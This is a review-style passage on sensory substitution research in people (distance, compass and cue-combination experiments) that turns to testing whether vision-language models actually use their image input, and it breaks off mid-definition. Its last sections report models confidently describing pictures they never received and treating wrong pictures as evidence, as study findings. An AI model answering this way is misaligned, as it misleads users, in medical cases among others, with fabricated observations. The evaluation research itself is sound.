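Siegle and Warren (2007), in *Distance perception in visual-to-tactile sensory substitution*, tried to separate perception from deduction more directly, in work that they described at length in a 2010 paper. Their device had a light sensor on one finger and a single motor on the back, which buzzed whenever the finger pointed at a light. One buzz has no shape or size, so the wearer can find the distance of the light only by combining the buzz with the position of the arm. If the finger points at the light from two places a distance b apart, and the lines of pointing make angles α and β with the line joining those places, then the distance of the light from that line is

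d = b · sin α · sin β / sin(α + β)

Siegle and Warren told 11 blindfolded people to attend to things like the angle of their arm, which amounts to solving this problem consciously. They told 20 others to ignore their arms and attend to the light. In each of 60 trials, participants explored for two minutes and then guided a marker by sight to where they thought the light had been, without ever learning how close they were. Those who attended to the light became more accurate, a few of them almost as accurate as people who could see it, while those who attended to their arms did not improve. Participants for whom the light felt more "solid" also made smaller errors.

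Siegle and Warren then moved the sensor to the other hand for some participants and turned the bodies of others by 90 degrees. Accuracy did not change significantly in either group. The groups had only 11 and 9 people, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that participants had learned more than which arm posture went with which distance.

Siegle and Warren conclude that the devices let people perceive distant objects rather than infer them, which is probably too strong. Consciously calculating a light's position is a poor way to find it, and most skills suffer when people monitor their own limbs, including skills that aren't senses, such as typing. The solidity ratings are also ambiguous, because a light may feel more solid to people who are already locating it well. The experiment does show that people can succeed without deliberate calculation.

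Briscoe uses this research to argue that control of the camera matters only because of the information it provides. Normally, a pattern of pressure on the back means that something is touching it. To interpret the pattern differently, the brain needs evidence against contact, which it gets when the pattern changes as the camera moves. To place an object in the surrounding space, it also needs to know where the camera is pointing. People who move the camera themselves get both kinds of evidence from their muscles and from their own commands to move. On Briscoe's view, someone who got equally good information about the camera in another way should also come to perceive objects at a distance.

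Briscoe's main support comes from a different field, the study of how people adapt to prisms that shift the visual scene sideways. People who wear these prisms gradually learn to reach accurately again. Early experiments suggested that they adapt only if they move their own hands, but later ones found that people also adapt when someone else moves their hands, or even when they keep still, as long as the mismatch between what they see and what they feel is obvious. The parallel makes his explanation plausible, but it still needs to be tested on passive wearers of a substitution device who know where its camera is pointing.

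### Seeing with the skin or the brain

Bach-y-Rita's group first wrote that users were seeing with the skin, and later that they were seeing with the brain. They reasoned that eyes only supply the brain with signals, so if signals from another organ carry the same spatial information and the brain learns to extract it, the result should also count as seeing. Others make the weaker claim that users perceive distant things, but through touch, hearing, or a new kind of sense.

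The best behavioural evidence for perception comes from reactions that leave users little time to decode the signal. Trained users of the tactile system flinched when an object's image suddenly grew on their skin, as it would if the object were approaching. Trained users of sound-based devices can recognise an object at different sizes and orientations, and some visual illusions affect them too.

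Brain scans provide further support, showing that the visual cortex of blind people becomes more active after practice with either tactile or auditory devices. Deroy and Auvray also discuss a 2007 study by Amir Amedi and colleagues of a brain area that normally responds to the shapes of things people see or touch. This area also responded when expert vOICe users recognised objects from shape information in the sounds, but not when people had merely memorised which sound went with which object. This contrast is close to the distinction between a shared internal state and a learned pairing, although it concerns only one concept, shape, and provides little evidence about what the users experienced.

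Activity in the visual cortex is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also occurs when blind people read Braille or recall words. In sighted users and those who lost their sight late in life, the activity may come from imagining what an object looks like. Ron Kupers and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the visual cortex directly in people who had trained with the tongue display. Three of eight early-blind people and one of five late-blind people felt tingling on the tongue, so the visual cortex had evidently become involved in handling signals from the tongue, but none of them reported a visual sensation.

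Individual reports of vision face a similar difficulty. A late-blind vOICe user known as P.F. described how she came to experience depth, smooth movement and eventually colours. The vOICe conveys brightness but not colour, so the colours presumably came from her memory of what familiar things look like. Among 26 sighted beginners, Haigh and colleagues found that musical training correlated with better scores on the letter test, while vivid visual imagery did not. Beginners seem to rely on listening skills, though this may change after years of practice.

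### Mastery of movement and the north belt

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and Noë proposed in 2001 that perceiving consists in practical mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. For example, an object's image grows as we approach it and slides to the left when we turn to the right. The tactile vision system follows the same rules, so on this account its users can acquire something like sight by learning them, even though the signals arrive through the skin. The account explains why control of the camera seemed so important. It less easily explains the results of Siegle and Warren's participants who switched hands without an obvious loss of accuracy, although a defender could reply that the relation between pointing direction and buzz had stayed the same.

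Nobody is born knowing how the position of north around their waist changes as they move, so the belt is a good test of the theory. König and colleagues asked nine people to wear it whenever they were awake for seven weeks and to train with it outdoors for about an hour and a half a day. Five others did the same amount of training without a belt.

The wearers' experience appears to have changed. Their ratings of how well they grasped the layout of their surroundings rose from week to week, while the control group's did not. One wearer wrote that "space is getting wider and deeper", because it now included the direction of things out of sight. It is less clear whether the vibration faded from awareness. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* reports that wearers in earlier research stopped noticing it, and some of König and colleagues' participants said they used it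 without thinking. But ratings of conscious attention to the belt rose over the seven weeks. Participants who agreed that they felt the signal as vibration also tended to agree that they felt it as something other than vibration, so the questionnaire may not have captured what they meant.

The other results were weaker. Wearers spent more time in REM sleep on the first night of training, as the team had predicted for someone learning a physical skill. The team had also expected an increase in a type of brain wave associated with such learning, but it decreased. Brain scans showed changes in areas for movement and navigation, but these did not differ significantly between wearers and controls. The belt did not significantly improve performance on a task that required people to find their way back to a starting point. The data are compatible with the sensorimotor account, as König and colleagues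 say, but also with several others.

A larger study by Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, did find better performance. They note that the earlier return task covered only about 20 metres, a distance over which the inner ear may be enough. They had 27 people train with the belt for six weeks and then explore a virtual town for two and a half hours, and compared them with 26 people who had no belt. The belt group pointed towards buildings with a median error about 10 degrees smaller and reached their targets about 44 seconds sooner. These gains are modest, and the researchers treated thousands of answers from 53 people as independent in their statistical tests, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

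The belt was also on during those tasks, so the wearers may just have read it like a compass. In another task, they pointed north with the belt off, far more accurately than the controls. That comparison is uninformative because the controls had never learned where north was, but the wearers had clearly retained something they had learned about the town from the belt.

### Using a device as a form of reading

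Deroy and Auvray think that researchers have been too quick to treat the devices as senses. Auvray had herself led the experiment with the cardboard. Their alternative is that using a device is like reading, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who learn to read gain access through their eyes to words they previously knew only by ear, but they do not hear the page.
2. They can do this because they already understand speech, and because they have learned a conventional code that connects letters to it.
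3. People who learn to use a device also learn a code, and they rely on what they already know about plants, keys or right angles.
4. Ordinary senses do not depend in this way on another sense and on existing concepts.
5. Using a device is therefore more like reading than like seeing, hearing or touching.

On this view, practice gives people a second way to get knowledge they can already get by other means. The process can become fast and automatic, and the user may stop noticing the signals, just as skilled readers stop noticing the shapes of letters and are aware of what the words mean. This explains distal attribution without positing a new sense.

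The account also explains some patterns in learning. vOICe users recognise new objects faster if the objects belong to the same categories as those used in training, which suggests that users rely partly on knowledge about kinds of things. Blindfolded beginners can identify images better than chance before any practice if someone has explained the conversion rules to them. Explicit rules can also help people decipher an unfamiliar script, but nobody needs them to start seeing. And if users are reading, we would expect them to be slow, to need effort and to have trouble with several objects, because readers also take in only a few words at a time.

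Deroy and Auvray make predictions that could distinguish their account from its rivals. Just as readers often overlook the error in "jugde" because they recognise the whole word, experienced vOICe users should miss a small reversed feature in the sound of a familiar object. With an unfamiliar or complicated object, they should go back to deciphering it feature by feature, as beginning readers do with long words.

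### Replies to the reading account

Jennifer Corns replies in *Disambiguating the Perceptual Assumption* that Deroy and Auvray are attacking three separate claims: that using a device is like using a known sense such as sight, that it is like using a new sense, and that it is a perceptual process of some kind. Each claim needs different evidence to refute it. The devices' low speed and poor detail count heavily against the first claim, but users could still be perceiving in some way. A person with very poor eyesight also recognises few things at a glance, and only with effort, but still sees them.

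The devices' low capacity could explain many of their limits, even if using them is nothing like reading. A display with 144 points would give a blurred and narrow view even if the brain treated its signal exactly as it treats an eye's. Deroy and Auvray believe that the need to learn a code sets a further limit that better hardware will not remove. Testing this would require comparing devices that convey equal amounts of information but differ in how natural their codes are.

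The code may also depend less on convention than the comparison suggests. Haigh and colleagues deny that the vOICe's rules are arbitrary, because people already tend to associate high pitch with high positions. The comparison fits tactile devices even less well, since a circle on the skin has the same shape as the circle in front of the camera. Deroy and Auvray accept that their account suits the vOICe better than tactile devices.

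The fourth step of their argument is the most doubtful. Infants' senses develop with use, and experts such as radiologists train for years to see what others miss, often with verbal instruction and extensive background knowledge. Deroy and Auvray also mention that shapes felt through a device lack the pleasant or unpleasant associations they have when seen. But they concede that people who gain sight after cataract surgery at first find faces and colours similarly empty, and nobody denies that these patients see.

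The accounts may each be right about some users and some tasks. In one study, blindfolded people using the vOICe more often compared the experience to seeing when locating objects and to hearing when identifying them. A few said it was like having sonar. Flinching from a growing image looks perceptual, while naming an unfamiliar object from its soundscape looks much more like reading, and one person could do both with the same device.

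### From device users to models

Both a perceiver and a skilled decoder can walk around a chair, so we cannot tell from success at a task which of them a system resembles. A system that decodes can still gain knowledge. Someone who reads in a letter that a house has burned down knows something about the house without having seen the fire. Likewise, the belt wearers knew where north lay in the virtual town, whether they had felt its direction or worked it out. A model with a thermal camera might still know something about the temperature of the stove even if it were decoding.

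The reading account describes well how developers add a modality to a finished language model, since the connector links pictures to relations that the model has already learned from words. Harnad would point out that human readers, unlike a text-trained model, have seen and handled some of the things they read about.

Some devices now resemble tools more than senses. *Re-imagining sensory substitution through gestural control* describes how image-recognition software can identify objects and distances before the device converts the result into sound or touch. The wearer may learn that a door is three metres ahead, but has little chance of noticing anything the software was not designed to report. A model that receives a line of text from a thermal camera similarly has little chance of noticing what the text leaves out.

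Some of the human evidence has no counterpart in models. A language model can say that a signal seems to come from an object in front of it because people have written such sentences, so its testimony is even weaker evidence than Guarniero's. Effort is also hard to define for a network that does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. Patterns of error are more useful. Researchers can change the category of object, the position of the sensor or the conversion rule and test whether performance holds up, as Siegle and Warren did when they moved the sensor to the other hand. With people, psychologists can also test whether the new signal combines with the existing senses and whether it affects judgments when the wearer tries to ignore it.

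## How psychologists measure whether a new signal has joined perception

People usually judge a property of the world from several sources of information at once, which psychologists call cues. Someone reaching for a cup can tell how far away it is from its apparent size and from the difference between the two eyes' views. Adults merge familiar cues in a way that a simple formula predicts, so researchers can check whether people treat the signal from a new device the same way. These tests rely on people's errors rather than their descriptions of how the signal feels, which avoids some of the difficulties with reports of distal attribution.

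### The ideal-observer rule

Suppose someone judges how far away an object is by sight and by a tone whose pitch depends on distance. Over many attempts, the estimates from sight scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of σ₁, and those from the tone with a standard deviation of σ₂. The person answers with a weighted average, giving sight a weight of w and the tone a weight of 1 − w. If the errors of the two cues are independent, the variance of the answers is

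σ² = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², and therefore

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each cue gets a weight in proportion to 1/σ², which psychologists call its reliability. Putting this weight back into the first formula gives the smallest variance that a weighted average can achieve:

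σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

An ideal observer is an imaginary person who combines cues by weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. If the typical error is 3 cm by sight and 4 cm by the tone, the variances are 9 and 16. Sight then gets a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, and the tone gets 0.36. The combined variance is 144/25, or 5.76, so the typical error falls to 2.4 cm, which is smaller than with sight alone even though the tone is the less precise cue.

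People can come close to this. As Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning new perceptual skills*, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks showed in 2002 that adults judged the size of objects more precisely with sight and touch together than with either alone, and the improvement was about as large as the formula predicts. Later experiments found the same for many other pairs of familiar cues.

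Researchers can therefore test whether people are more precise with the new signal added than with their better single cue alone, and whether they re-weight the signal, relying on it less when it becomes less reliable. A gain in precision does not show that someone has found the best weights. In the example, a plain average of the two cues would have an error of 2.5 cm, only slightly more than the 2.4 cm from the best weights.

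The rule also assumes that neither cue is biased, so *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space* treats calibration (getting the new signal to agree with a person's existing sense of space) as a separate challenge from weighting. The assumption of independent errors matters too. If the errors of sight and tone had a correlation of 0.5, the best achievable error would be about 2.9 cm, and an experiment would have trouble detecting such a small improvement on 3 cm.

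### Why switching can look like re-weighting

Researchers measure a cue's weight by making two cues disagree slightly and seeing where the average answer falls between them. Suppose sight indicates 50 cm and the tone indicates 52 cm. If the answers average 50.72 cm, the tone seems to have a weight of 0.36.

But the person may be switching between the cues instead of averaging them. Someone who follows sight on 64% of trials and the tone on the other 36% will also give answers that average 50.72 cm. If fog then doubles the error of sight to 6 cm, an ideal observer lowers the weight on sight from 0.64 to 0.31. A person who switches can produce the same change by following sight on 31% of trials. Re-weighting therefore shows that how much someone relies on a cue depends on its reliability, but it doesn't show that the cues have merged.

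Switching has a different effect on precision. When the cues agree, a person who follows sight with probability p has a variance of

σ² = pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₂²

The switcher's variance always lies between the variances of the two cues, so it can never be smaller than the better cue's. With p = 0.64, it is 11.52, which gives an error of about 3.4 cm, larger than if the switcher had ignored the tone.

There is good evidence that people sometimes do this with a new device. In *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation*, Goeke, Planera and colleagues (2016) seated blindfolded people on a rotating platform and gave them a belt that vibrated to signal rotation. Participants, who had no training with the belt, judged which of two turns was larger using the belt, their own sense of turning, or both.

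Goeke and colleagues then compared several models of how the 23 people in the analysis used the two cues, with a measure of fit on which values near 1 are best. Ideal averaging scored 4.34, switching scored 1.67, and a model in which each person used only one cue scored 1.64. The best score, 1.09, came from a switching model that took the probability of using each cue from participants' questionnaire answers. Untrained users apparently relied on whichever cue they believed in, which was not always the more helpful one.

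### A pitch that signals depth

Scheller and colleagues compared a new cue with familiar ones in the same people. They showed 78 adults a square of random dots twice, at different simulated distances, and asked whether the second was nearer or further. The familiar cues were the square's size and the difference between the two eyes' views (disparity). The new cue was the pitch of a tone. Pitch rose with distance for some participants and fell for others, so any existing association between pitch and depth could not explain the group's results.

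Participants trained with the new cue for about an hour (336 trials). Over three further sessions, Scheller and colleagues tested three markers of normal perception: a gain in precision, re-weighting, and sensitivity to incongruence. To test sensitivity to incongruence, they reversed the relation between the cues, for example by playing the tone for "near" with a square that looked further away. The number of participants varies between comparisons because the researchers excluded people who could hardly use one of the cues alone.

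| Marker | Disparity and size (familiar) | Disparity and pitch (new) |
|---|---|---|
| More precise with both cues than with the better one | 52 of 70 people | 31 of 63 people |
| Relied less on disparity when it became noisier | 56 of 60 people | 50 of 55 people |
| Less precise when the cues were incongruent | 57 of 59 people | 50 of 59 people |

The group's gain in precision with the familiar cues did not differ significantly from the ideal observer's. Its precision did not improve with the new cue, although its re-weighting was as close to the ideal as it was with the familiar pair. Scheller and colleagues point out that switching between cues would explain this combination of results. Switching would also explain the sensitivity to incongruence, because anyone who follows a reversed tone on some trials will get those trials wrong.

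The new cue had less room to help, which could have hidden a real gain. When one cue is much noisier than the other, even an ideal observer benefits little from combining them. The worse cue was typically 1.57 times as noisy as the better one in the familiar pair and 1.98 times as noisy in the new pair. By the formula, combining the cues could therefore reduce error by about 16% in the familiar pair and 11% in the new pair. To check whether this mattered, Scheller and colleagues looked separately at 17 people whose cues were better matched, with a ratio below 1.5. This subgroup did not gain precision from the new cue either.

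Scheller and colleagues conclude that some people combined the new cue with disparity and others did not. This may be true, but the 31 people who gained precision are weak evidence for it. If everyone had followed the better cue, random measurement error would have produced an apparent gain in about half of them. The researchers reply that the gains were fairly consistent between two sessions. But only about a fifth of the variation in gains from the new cue came from stable differences between people, and one of the two consistency tests narrowly missed statistical significance. Stable differences could also arise even if nobody combined the cues, since people who switch between cues will reliably be less precise than people who always follow the better one.

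Eighteen of the 70 participants gained no precision from having both size and disparity, two familiar depth cues, but that does not mean they cannot perceive depth. Failing to gain precision in one experiment therefore does not show that someone is only decoding a new signal.

### An echo that signals distance

An earlier experiment from the same research group found that people do combine a new cue with vision. In *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, Negen, Wen and colleagues (2018) put 12 adults in a virtual seascape where a cartoon whale was hiding 10 to 35 metres away. Participants heard a click and then an artificial echo, which came later when the whale was further away. They also saw a patch of bubbles that was widest where the whale was most likely to be. Another 12 people who tried the echoes without training could not use them, so the skill was new.

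The main group spent two sessions of about an hour learning to use the echo. In the third session, their squared error was 17% smaller with both cues than with the better one alone. It was 20% smaller in the fourth session, when the researchers changed the frequency of the clicks and stopped giving feedback on trials with the new sound. In the fifth session, the researchers made the bubbles more reliable for half of the participants and less reliable for the others. All 12 changed their weights in the right direction, although they got no feedback on trials with both cues. The main tests treated trials rather than people as the unit of analysis, but an analysis of each participant's average error led to the same conclusion.

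Even so, participants fell short of the ideal observer, whose squared error would have been about another 26% smaller. In a second experiment, Negen and colleagues replaced the echo with a wrist motor that vibrated more strongly for distant targets, and again found both re-weighting and a gain in precision. This makes it less likely that the first result came from an unusual group of 12 people.

Young children often switch between cues, and many do not combine them until they are about ten. Some researchers had explained this by proposing that people need about ten years of experience with any pair of cues before they can combine them. The whale experiment contradicts that explanation. Adults needed only a few hours, so they must have brought something to the task that young children lack.

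Several differences between the experiments could explain why the pitch did not help the group in the later one. Negen and colleagues gave people about twice as much training and kept giving feedback on trials with both cues in the third session. They also adjusted the bubbles to each person's skill with the echo, which left more room for improvement. Scheller and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies were small and may have included more people who combine cues readily. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

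The tasks also differed in that the bubbles displayed their own uncertainty, and participants could move an arrow to any position and take as long as they wanted. A participant could have noted the middle of the bubbles, estimated the distance from the echo and deliberately pointed somewhere in between. This would produce a real gain in precision that switching between cues from trial to trial cannot explain, but it would be more like a navigator comparing two instruments than like seeing depth with two eyes. A gain in precision therefore shows that both cues contributed to the answer, but not whether they were combined in perception or in deliberate reasoning.

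### A tone that signals weight

People can usually override a deliberate judgment more easily than a perceptual illusion, so researchers also test whether new signals produce illusions. We expect a larger object to be heavier and use more force to lift it, but if a large and a small object weigh the same, the small one feels heavier. This size-weight illusion persists when people know the weights are equal, so it is unlikely to come from conscious use of that knowledge.

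*A new audio cue to object weight resembles a naturalistic weight cue* (Negen, Slater and Nardini, 2025) tested whether a tone would have both effects. First, 48 people lifted boxes by a handle that measured the force of their fingers. Two boxes were small, weighing 400 and 600 grams, and two were large, weighing 600 and 800 grams. Boxes of the same size looked identical, so only a tone could indicate which was heavier.

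After 32 practice lifts, participants adjusted their force to the weight more accurately when they heard the tone. The measurement came from the start of the lift, usually well before the box left the table, so it reflected planning rather than a reaction to the weight. The effect was reliable but small. Participants knew that the tones indicated weight and could use them on purpose. The result therefore shows that a new signal can guide a skilled movement, but not that it does so automatically.

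In the second experiment, 31 people learned which tones went with seven weights of otherwise identical coffee cups. When they heard only a tone, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true weights. They then lifted the same 500-gram cup twice, once with the tone for 300 grams and once with the tone for 700 grams. They judged the cup to be about 22% lighter with the 300-gram tone, whereas it should have felt heavier if the tone had worked as size does. The same people showed the usual illusion with two jars of equal weight, judging the smaller one to be about 40% heavier.

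As Negen and colleagues note, participants could have been averaging the tone with the feel of the cup, or switching between the two. The experiment lasted an hour at most, which may have been too short for an illusion to develop. Learned cues can produce weight illusions, but apparently only after much more experience. Golfers, for example, feel that a practice ball is heavier than a real one of the same weight, while non-golfers feel no difference. Expert echolocators, who sense objects from the echoes of their own clicks, also experience the size-weight illusion.

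### Automatic use of a compass signal

Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues built the NaviEar, a device that uses sound to indicate north. It imitates the way sailors can judge the wind's direction by how loud it is in each ear. The device plays a bubbling sound that is loud in both ears when the wearer faces north and silent when they face south. In *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?* (2022), Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues describe how ten people, one of them an author of the study, practised with it for about five days while walking around Paris.

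The researchers tested whether participants had come to use the signal automatically, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for perception. Reading is also automatic. A skilled reader who sees the word "red" printed in blue ink has trouble ignoring the word when naming the ink colour, but does not see anything red. Failing a test of automatic use is therefore evidence against perception, but passing is compatible with either perception or automatic interpretation, as in reading.

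The strictest of the four tests measured interference. Witzel and colleagues told blindfolded participants to ignore the sound because it might mislead them, then had them walk a set path, such as four steps forward, a right turn and four more steps. On some trials, the sound changed too quickly when participants turned one way and too slowly when they turned the other. An automatic sense of north should have pulled them off course, but the researchers found no such effect before or after training.

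The other tests gave weak or mixed results. If the signal had joined perception, practised users should have struggled to adapt when the researchers rotated it away from north. They became slower on one task, but their errors did not increase significantly. Participants also had to detect when the signal stopped matching their movements during a walk. They were right 55% of the time before training and 62% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. In a fourth test, the device helped blindfolded people walk in a straight line, but it helped them just as much before training, which suggests that they were consulting it as they would a compass.

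Half of the participants, however, described after-effects once they had taken the device off, such as still hearing the sound change as they turned their heads, or knowing immediately where north was. From interviews alone, Witzel and colleagues might have concluded that the training had succeeded. But the study was small and could have missed a modest interference effect.

A more tightly controlled laboratory study did find an automatic effect. In *Sensory augmentation*, Schumann and O'Regan (2017) trained people with a compass sound that exaggerated or understated how far they had turned. This later changed how far they felt they had turned, even when the sound was off. They could not have been interpreting a sound that was absent, so the training must have altered their existing sense of rotation. But the sound closely imitated a distant natural source, so, as Witzel and colleagues observe,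 the effect may depend on how people already hear direction and may not show that they had acquired a new sense.

### Using a new signal under time pressure

A fast task leaves less time for deliberate calculation. Negen, Slater and Nardini (2024) used a virtual air-hockey table in *Sensory augmentation for a rapid motor task in a multisensory environment*. A puck crossed the table in one second, and the player had to hit it before it reached the near edge. A series of eight sounds indicated the puck's position, with higher pitches for positions further to the right. Dark panels hid most of the puck's path, but the puck became easier to see as it approached.

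Twenty participants completed 1,000 training trials and, on a different day, 1,000 test trials. Six did not learn to use the sound well enough to be included in the main analysis. The other 14 hit the puck more often with both cues than their better single cue would have allowed. They hit only about 10 to 30% of pucks with the sound alone, compared with roughly half by sight. A cue can evidently help when combined with another, even if people perform poorly with it alone.

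When players had both cues, they began to accelerate towards the puck's path about 100 milliseconds earlier than when they had only vision. Negen and colleagues suggest that the sound may have guided the early plan and vision the later corrections. If so, players could have benefited without merging the two cues into one estimate of the puck's position. Switching cues within a trial can produce better performance than the better cue alone if each cue is more useful at a different moment, although switching only between trials cannot. The experiment therefore shows that a new signal can contribute to fast action, but it is weaker evidence for cue combination than the whale experiment.

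### Transfer between fingers

If people have learned more than a set of pairings between signals and responses, practice with one version of a device should help them use another. Bilal, Bongers and Jacobs (2026) tested this in *Specificity and flexibility in sensory substitution*, with a glove that works much like Siegle and Warren's device. The glove has one motor on the index finger and one on the thumb, and each vibrates when its own digit points at an object, more strongly when the object is nearer.

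As in Siegle and Warren's experiment, the wearer can locate the object from two lines of pointing, whether they come from two fingers at once or from one finger at two moments. The strength of the vibration also indicates distance, so one line of pointing may be enough. Someone who has learned these relations should be able to use them with either version of the glove.

Half of the 58 participants practised grasping blocks blindfolded with one active motor, and the other half with two. Both groups improved in both versions, which suggests that much of what they learned transferred. But transfer from two motors to one was incomplete. On the final one-motor test, people who had practised with two motors succeeded about 10 percentage points less often than those who had practised with one. The groups did not differ significantly on the final two-motor test.

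Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no group that skipped the practice. Everyone had made 24 attempts in the initial test, 12 with each version, and these alone could have improved performance somewhat on both. The change of click frequency in the whale experiment avoids this problem because participants got no feedback on the new sound. But it was a smaller change, since the delay between click and echo still meant the same thing.

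### Brain activity and experience

In *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation*, Nardini, Scheller and colleagues (2024) propose three measures of a new signal: perceptual function, neural representation and subjective experience. Perceptual function covers the tests of precision and weighting, and neural representation is where and how the brain carries the information. They predict that with long and well-designed training, a new signal will come to resemble familiar ones on all three.

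To study neural representation, psychologists train software to work out from a brain scan what depth a cue is signalling. If the software succeeds using activity from one area, that area carries information about depth. In one participant, for example, the software could read depth from visual areas when the cue was visual, and from auditory areas when it was a new sound. When the participant had both cues, the software could also read depth from areas later in visual processing. Researchers do the same with AI models when they train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states. Both methods show that the information is present, but not that the system uses it.

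Nardini and colleagues study experience through detailed interviews about particular moments in the task. Early interviews suggest that people at first attend to a familiar cue and a new one in turn, and may later experience them together, which would fit a change from switching between cues to combining them. But they offer these data only to show that the method is workable, and they have not yet followed people through long training with all three kinds of measurement.

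### A checklist for people and machines

Researchers can adapt most of these tests for an AI model, because the tests require only control over the inputs and a record of the answers. Interviews are the exception, because a model's reports about its experience are weak evidence.

Researchers can measure a person's precision by how much their answers to the same stimulus vary. A model may give the same answer every time, so they can instead measure how widely its errors scatter across many test items. They also need to check whether the errors from the two inputs are independent, since two encoders trained on similar data may fail on the same items.

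Tests of automatic use are harder to interpret with models. A person who tries to ignore a signal but still follows it is probably using it automatically, whereas a model that does so may just be bad at following instructions. Time pressure has no exact equivalent for models, but researchers can require a model to answer without first writing out its reasoning, which at least prevents it from averaging two readings in writing.

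| Check | What passing shows | What it leaves open | Use with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence: answers change when only the new signal changes | The system uses the signal | Whether it has learned more than fixed pairings | Carries over directly: remove or swap the input |
| Re-weighting: reliance falls when the signal becomes noisier | Reliance follows reliability | Whether the system merges cues or switches between them | Carries over, with the same ambiguity |
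| Gain in precision: errors are smaller with both cues than with the better one | Both cues contribute, and switching from trial to trial cannot explain the result | Whether the merging is deliberate, and whether each cue serves a different stage of the task | Carries over, if researchers measure errors across many items and check that they are independent |
| Automatic use: the signal affects judgments even when the user tries to ignore it | Use of the signal no longer depends on intention | Whether the user perceives or has become a fluent decoder | Carries over in part, because a model may fail to follow the instruction |
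| Transfer: practice helps with a changed device or code | The system has learned something that both versions share | How large a change it can cope with | Carries over well, if researchers know what the training data contained |

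## Checking that the model's answers depend on the new input

A model with a new encoder may give good answers without using the encoder's output. For example, if most of the stoves in a test are on, a model that always answers "hot" will seem good at reading a thermal camera. The first check is therefore to change the new input, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

### Four ways to change the input

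Researchers first record the model's answers to a set of questions with the right pictures. They then ask the same questions under four other conditions:

1. Remove the picture, so that the model gets only the question.
2. Replace the picture with a blank one or with random noise, so that the model gets picture vectors as usual but learns nothing about the scene.
3. Swap in a picture that belongs to another question.
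4. Change only the detail the question is about, for example by making one stove in a thermal picture cooler.

They should also repeat the original condition, because many models vary their answers to the same prompt, and some answers will change by chance.

If accuracy stays the same without pictures, the model didn't need them to do well on that test. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Training examples about pictures nearly always include the picture, so a missing one is unusual, and the model may do worse because it refuses to answer or produces something odd. Replacing the picture with a blank one keeps the usual format, but blank pictures are rare too. Swapping in another ordinary picture avoids this problem, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model needed the right picture. However, the new picture may happen to support the old answer. If it shows a completely different kind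 of scene, the model can also detect the mismatch from the general subject, without using any detail.

Changing a single detail is the strictest condition, because the rest of the scene stays the same and can't explain a change in the answer. But editing can leave traces, such as a stove-shaped black patch that still shows there was a stove.

A model can pass a test with one kind of altered input and fail badly with another. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) further trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with the right pictures, and on the same questions with blank pictures and a reply declining to answer. Afterwards, the model never treated a blank picture as evidence, but when it got a wrong picture, it answered about 92% of the time as though the picture supported the question. A developer who tested only with blank pictures would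 have missed this failure.

### Answers about pictures that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading VLMs 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, including X-rays, number plates and paintings. They call it a mirage when a model describes a picture it never received and expresses no doubt. All the recent models they tested, among them OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them did it 90 to 100% of the time.

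The descriptions were often specific. Given no image, Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and it reported illnesses more often than normal results. They falsely told the model that an image was attached, which made this test harsher than the others, but software can do the same when an upload fails.

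*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found mirage rates between 57% and 75% in 14 VLMs, across questions from ten subject areas.

A model that produces mirages may still depend heavily on the pictures it gets. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a picture contains a certain object. The models were right 94 to 98% of the time with the pictures and 50 to 57% without them, so they clearly used the pictures. Yet when the researchers offered "unknown" as a third answer, six of the seven never chose it when the picture was missing. Two of those six did choose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the picture. Removing a picture and covering it with noise therefore test different things, even though both leave the model with little information for answering the question.

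### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation based on what training rewards. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the right answer. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores pictures. The difference between their training losses is

loss(ignores V) − loss(uses V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the picture gives about the answer to someone who already knows the question. Suppose the wording of a yes/no question makes "yes" 90% likely. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, which is the most a model can gain from the picture, compared with 1 bit if the wording gave no hint. Training therefore rewards using the picture less when the wording makes the answer easier to guess.

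The equation does not explain why models fail to notice that a picture is missing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this failure to the training data, which contain no questions with missing or mismatched pictures. Training therefore never penalises a confident answer in that situation, and the model answers as if it had the kind of picture that usually goes with the question.

Their training experiments support this account. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated blank or wrong pictures as evidence 45% of the time. Training on ordinary questions with the right pictures raised this to 96%. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about the right pictures resulted in a rate of 77%, also above the original rate. When the training included blank pictures and two kinds of wrong picture, the rate fell to 6%, but the model also declined 22% of questions with the right picture, up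 from 2%.

Most of the remaining errors involved wrong pictures from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The model has to read such a picture closely to see that it does not fit the question. People find this difficult too, and two human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 such answers, compared with only 13 of 140 answers about blank pictures. The percentages are probably too high, because human reviewers upheld only about 60% of the mirages that the automated judge reported.

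### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also ran models on standard benchmarks with and without the pictures, and defined a *mirage score*:

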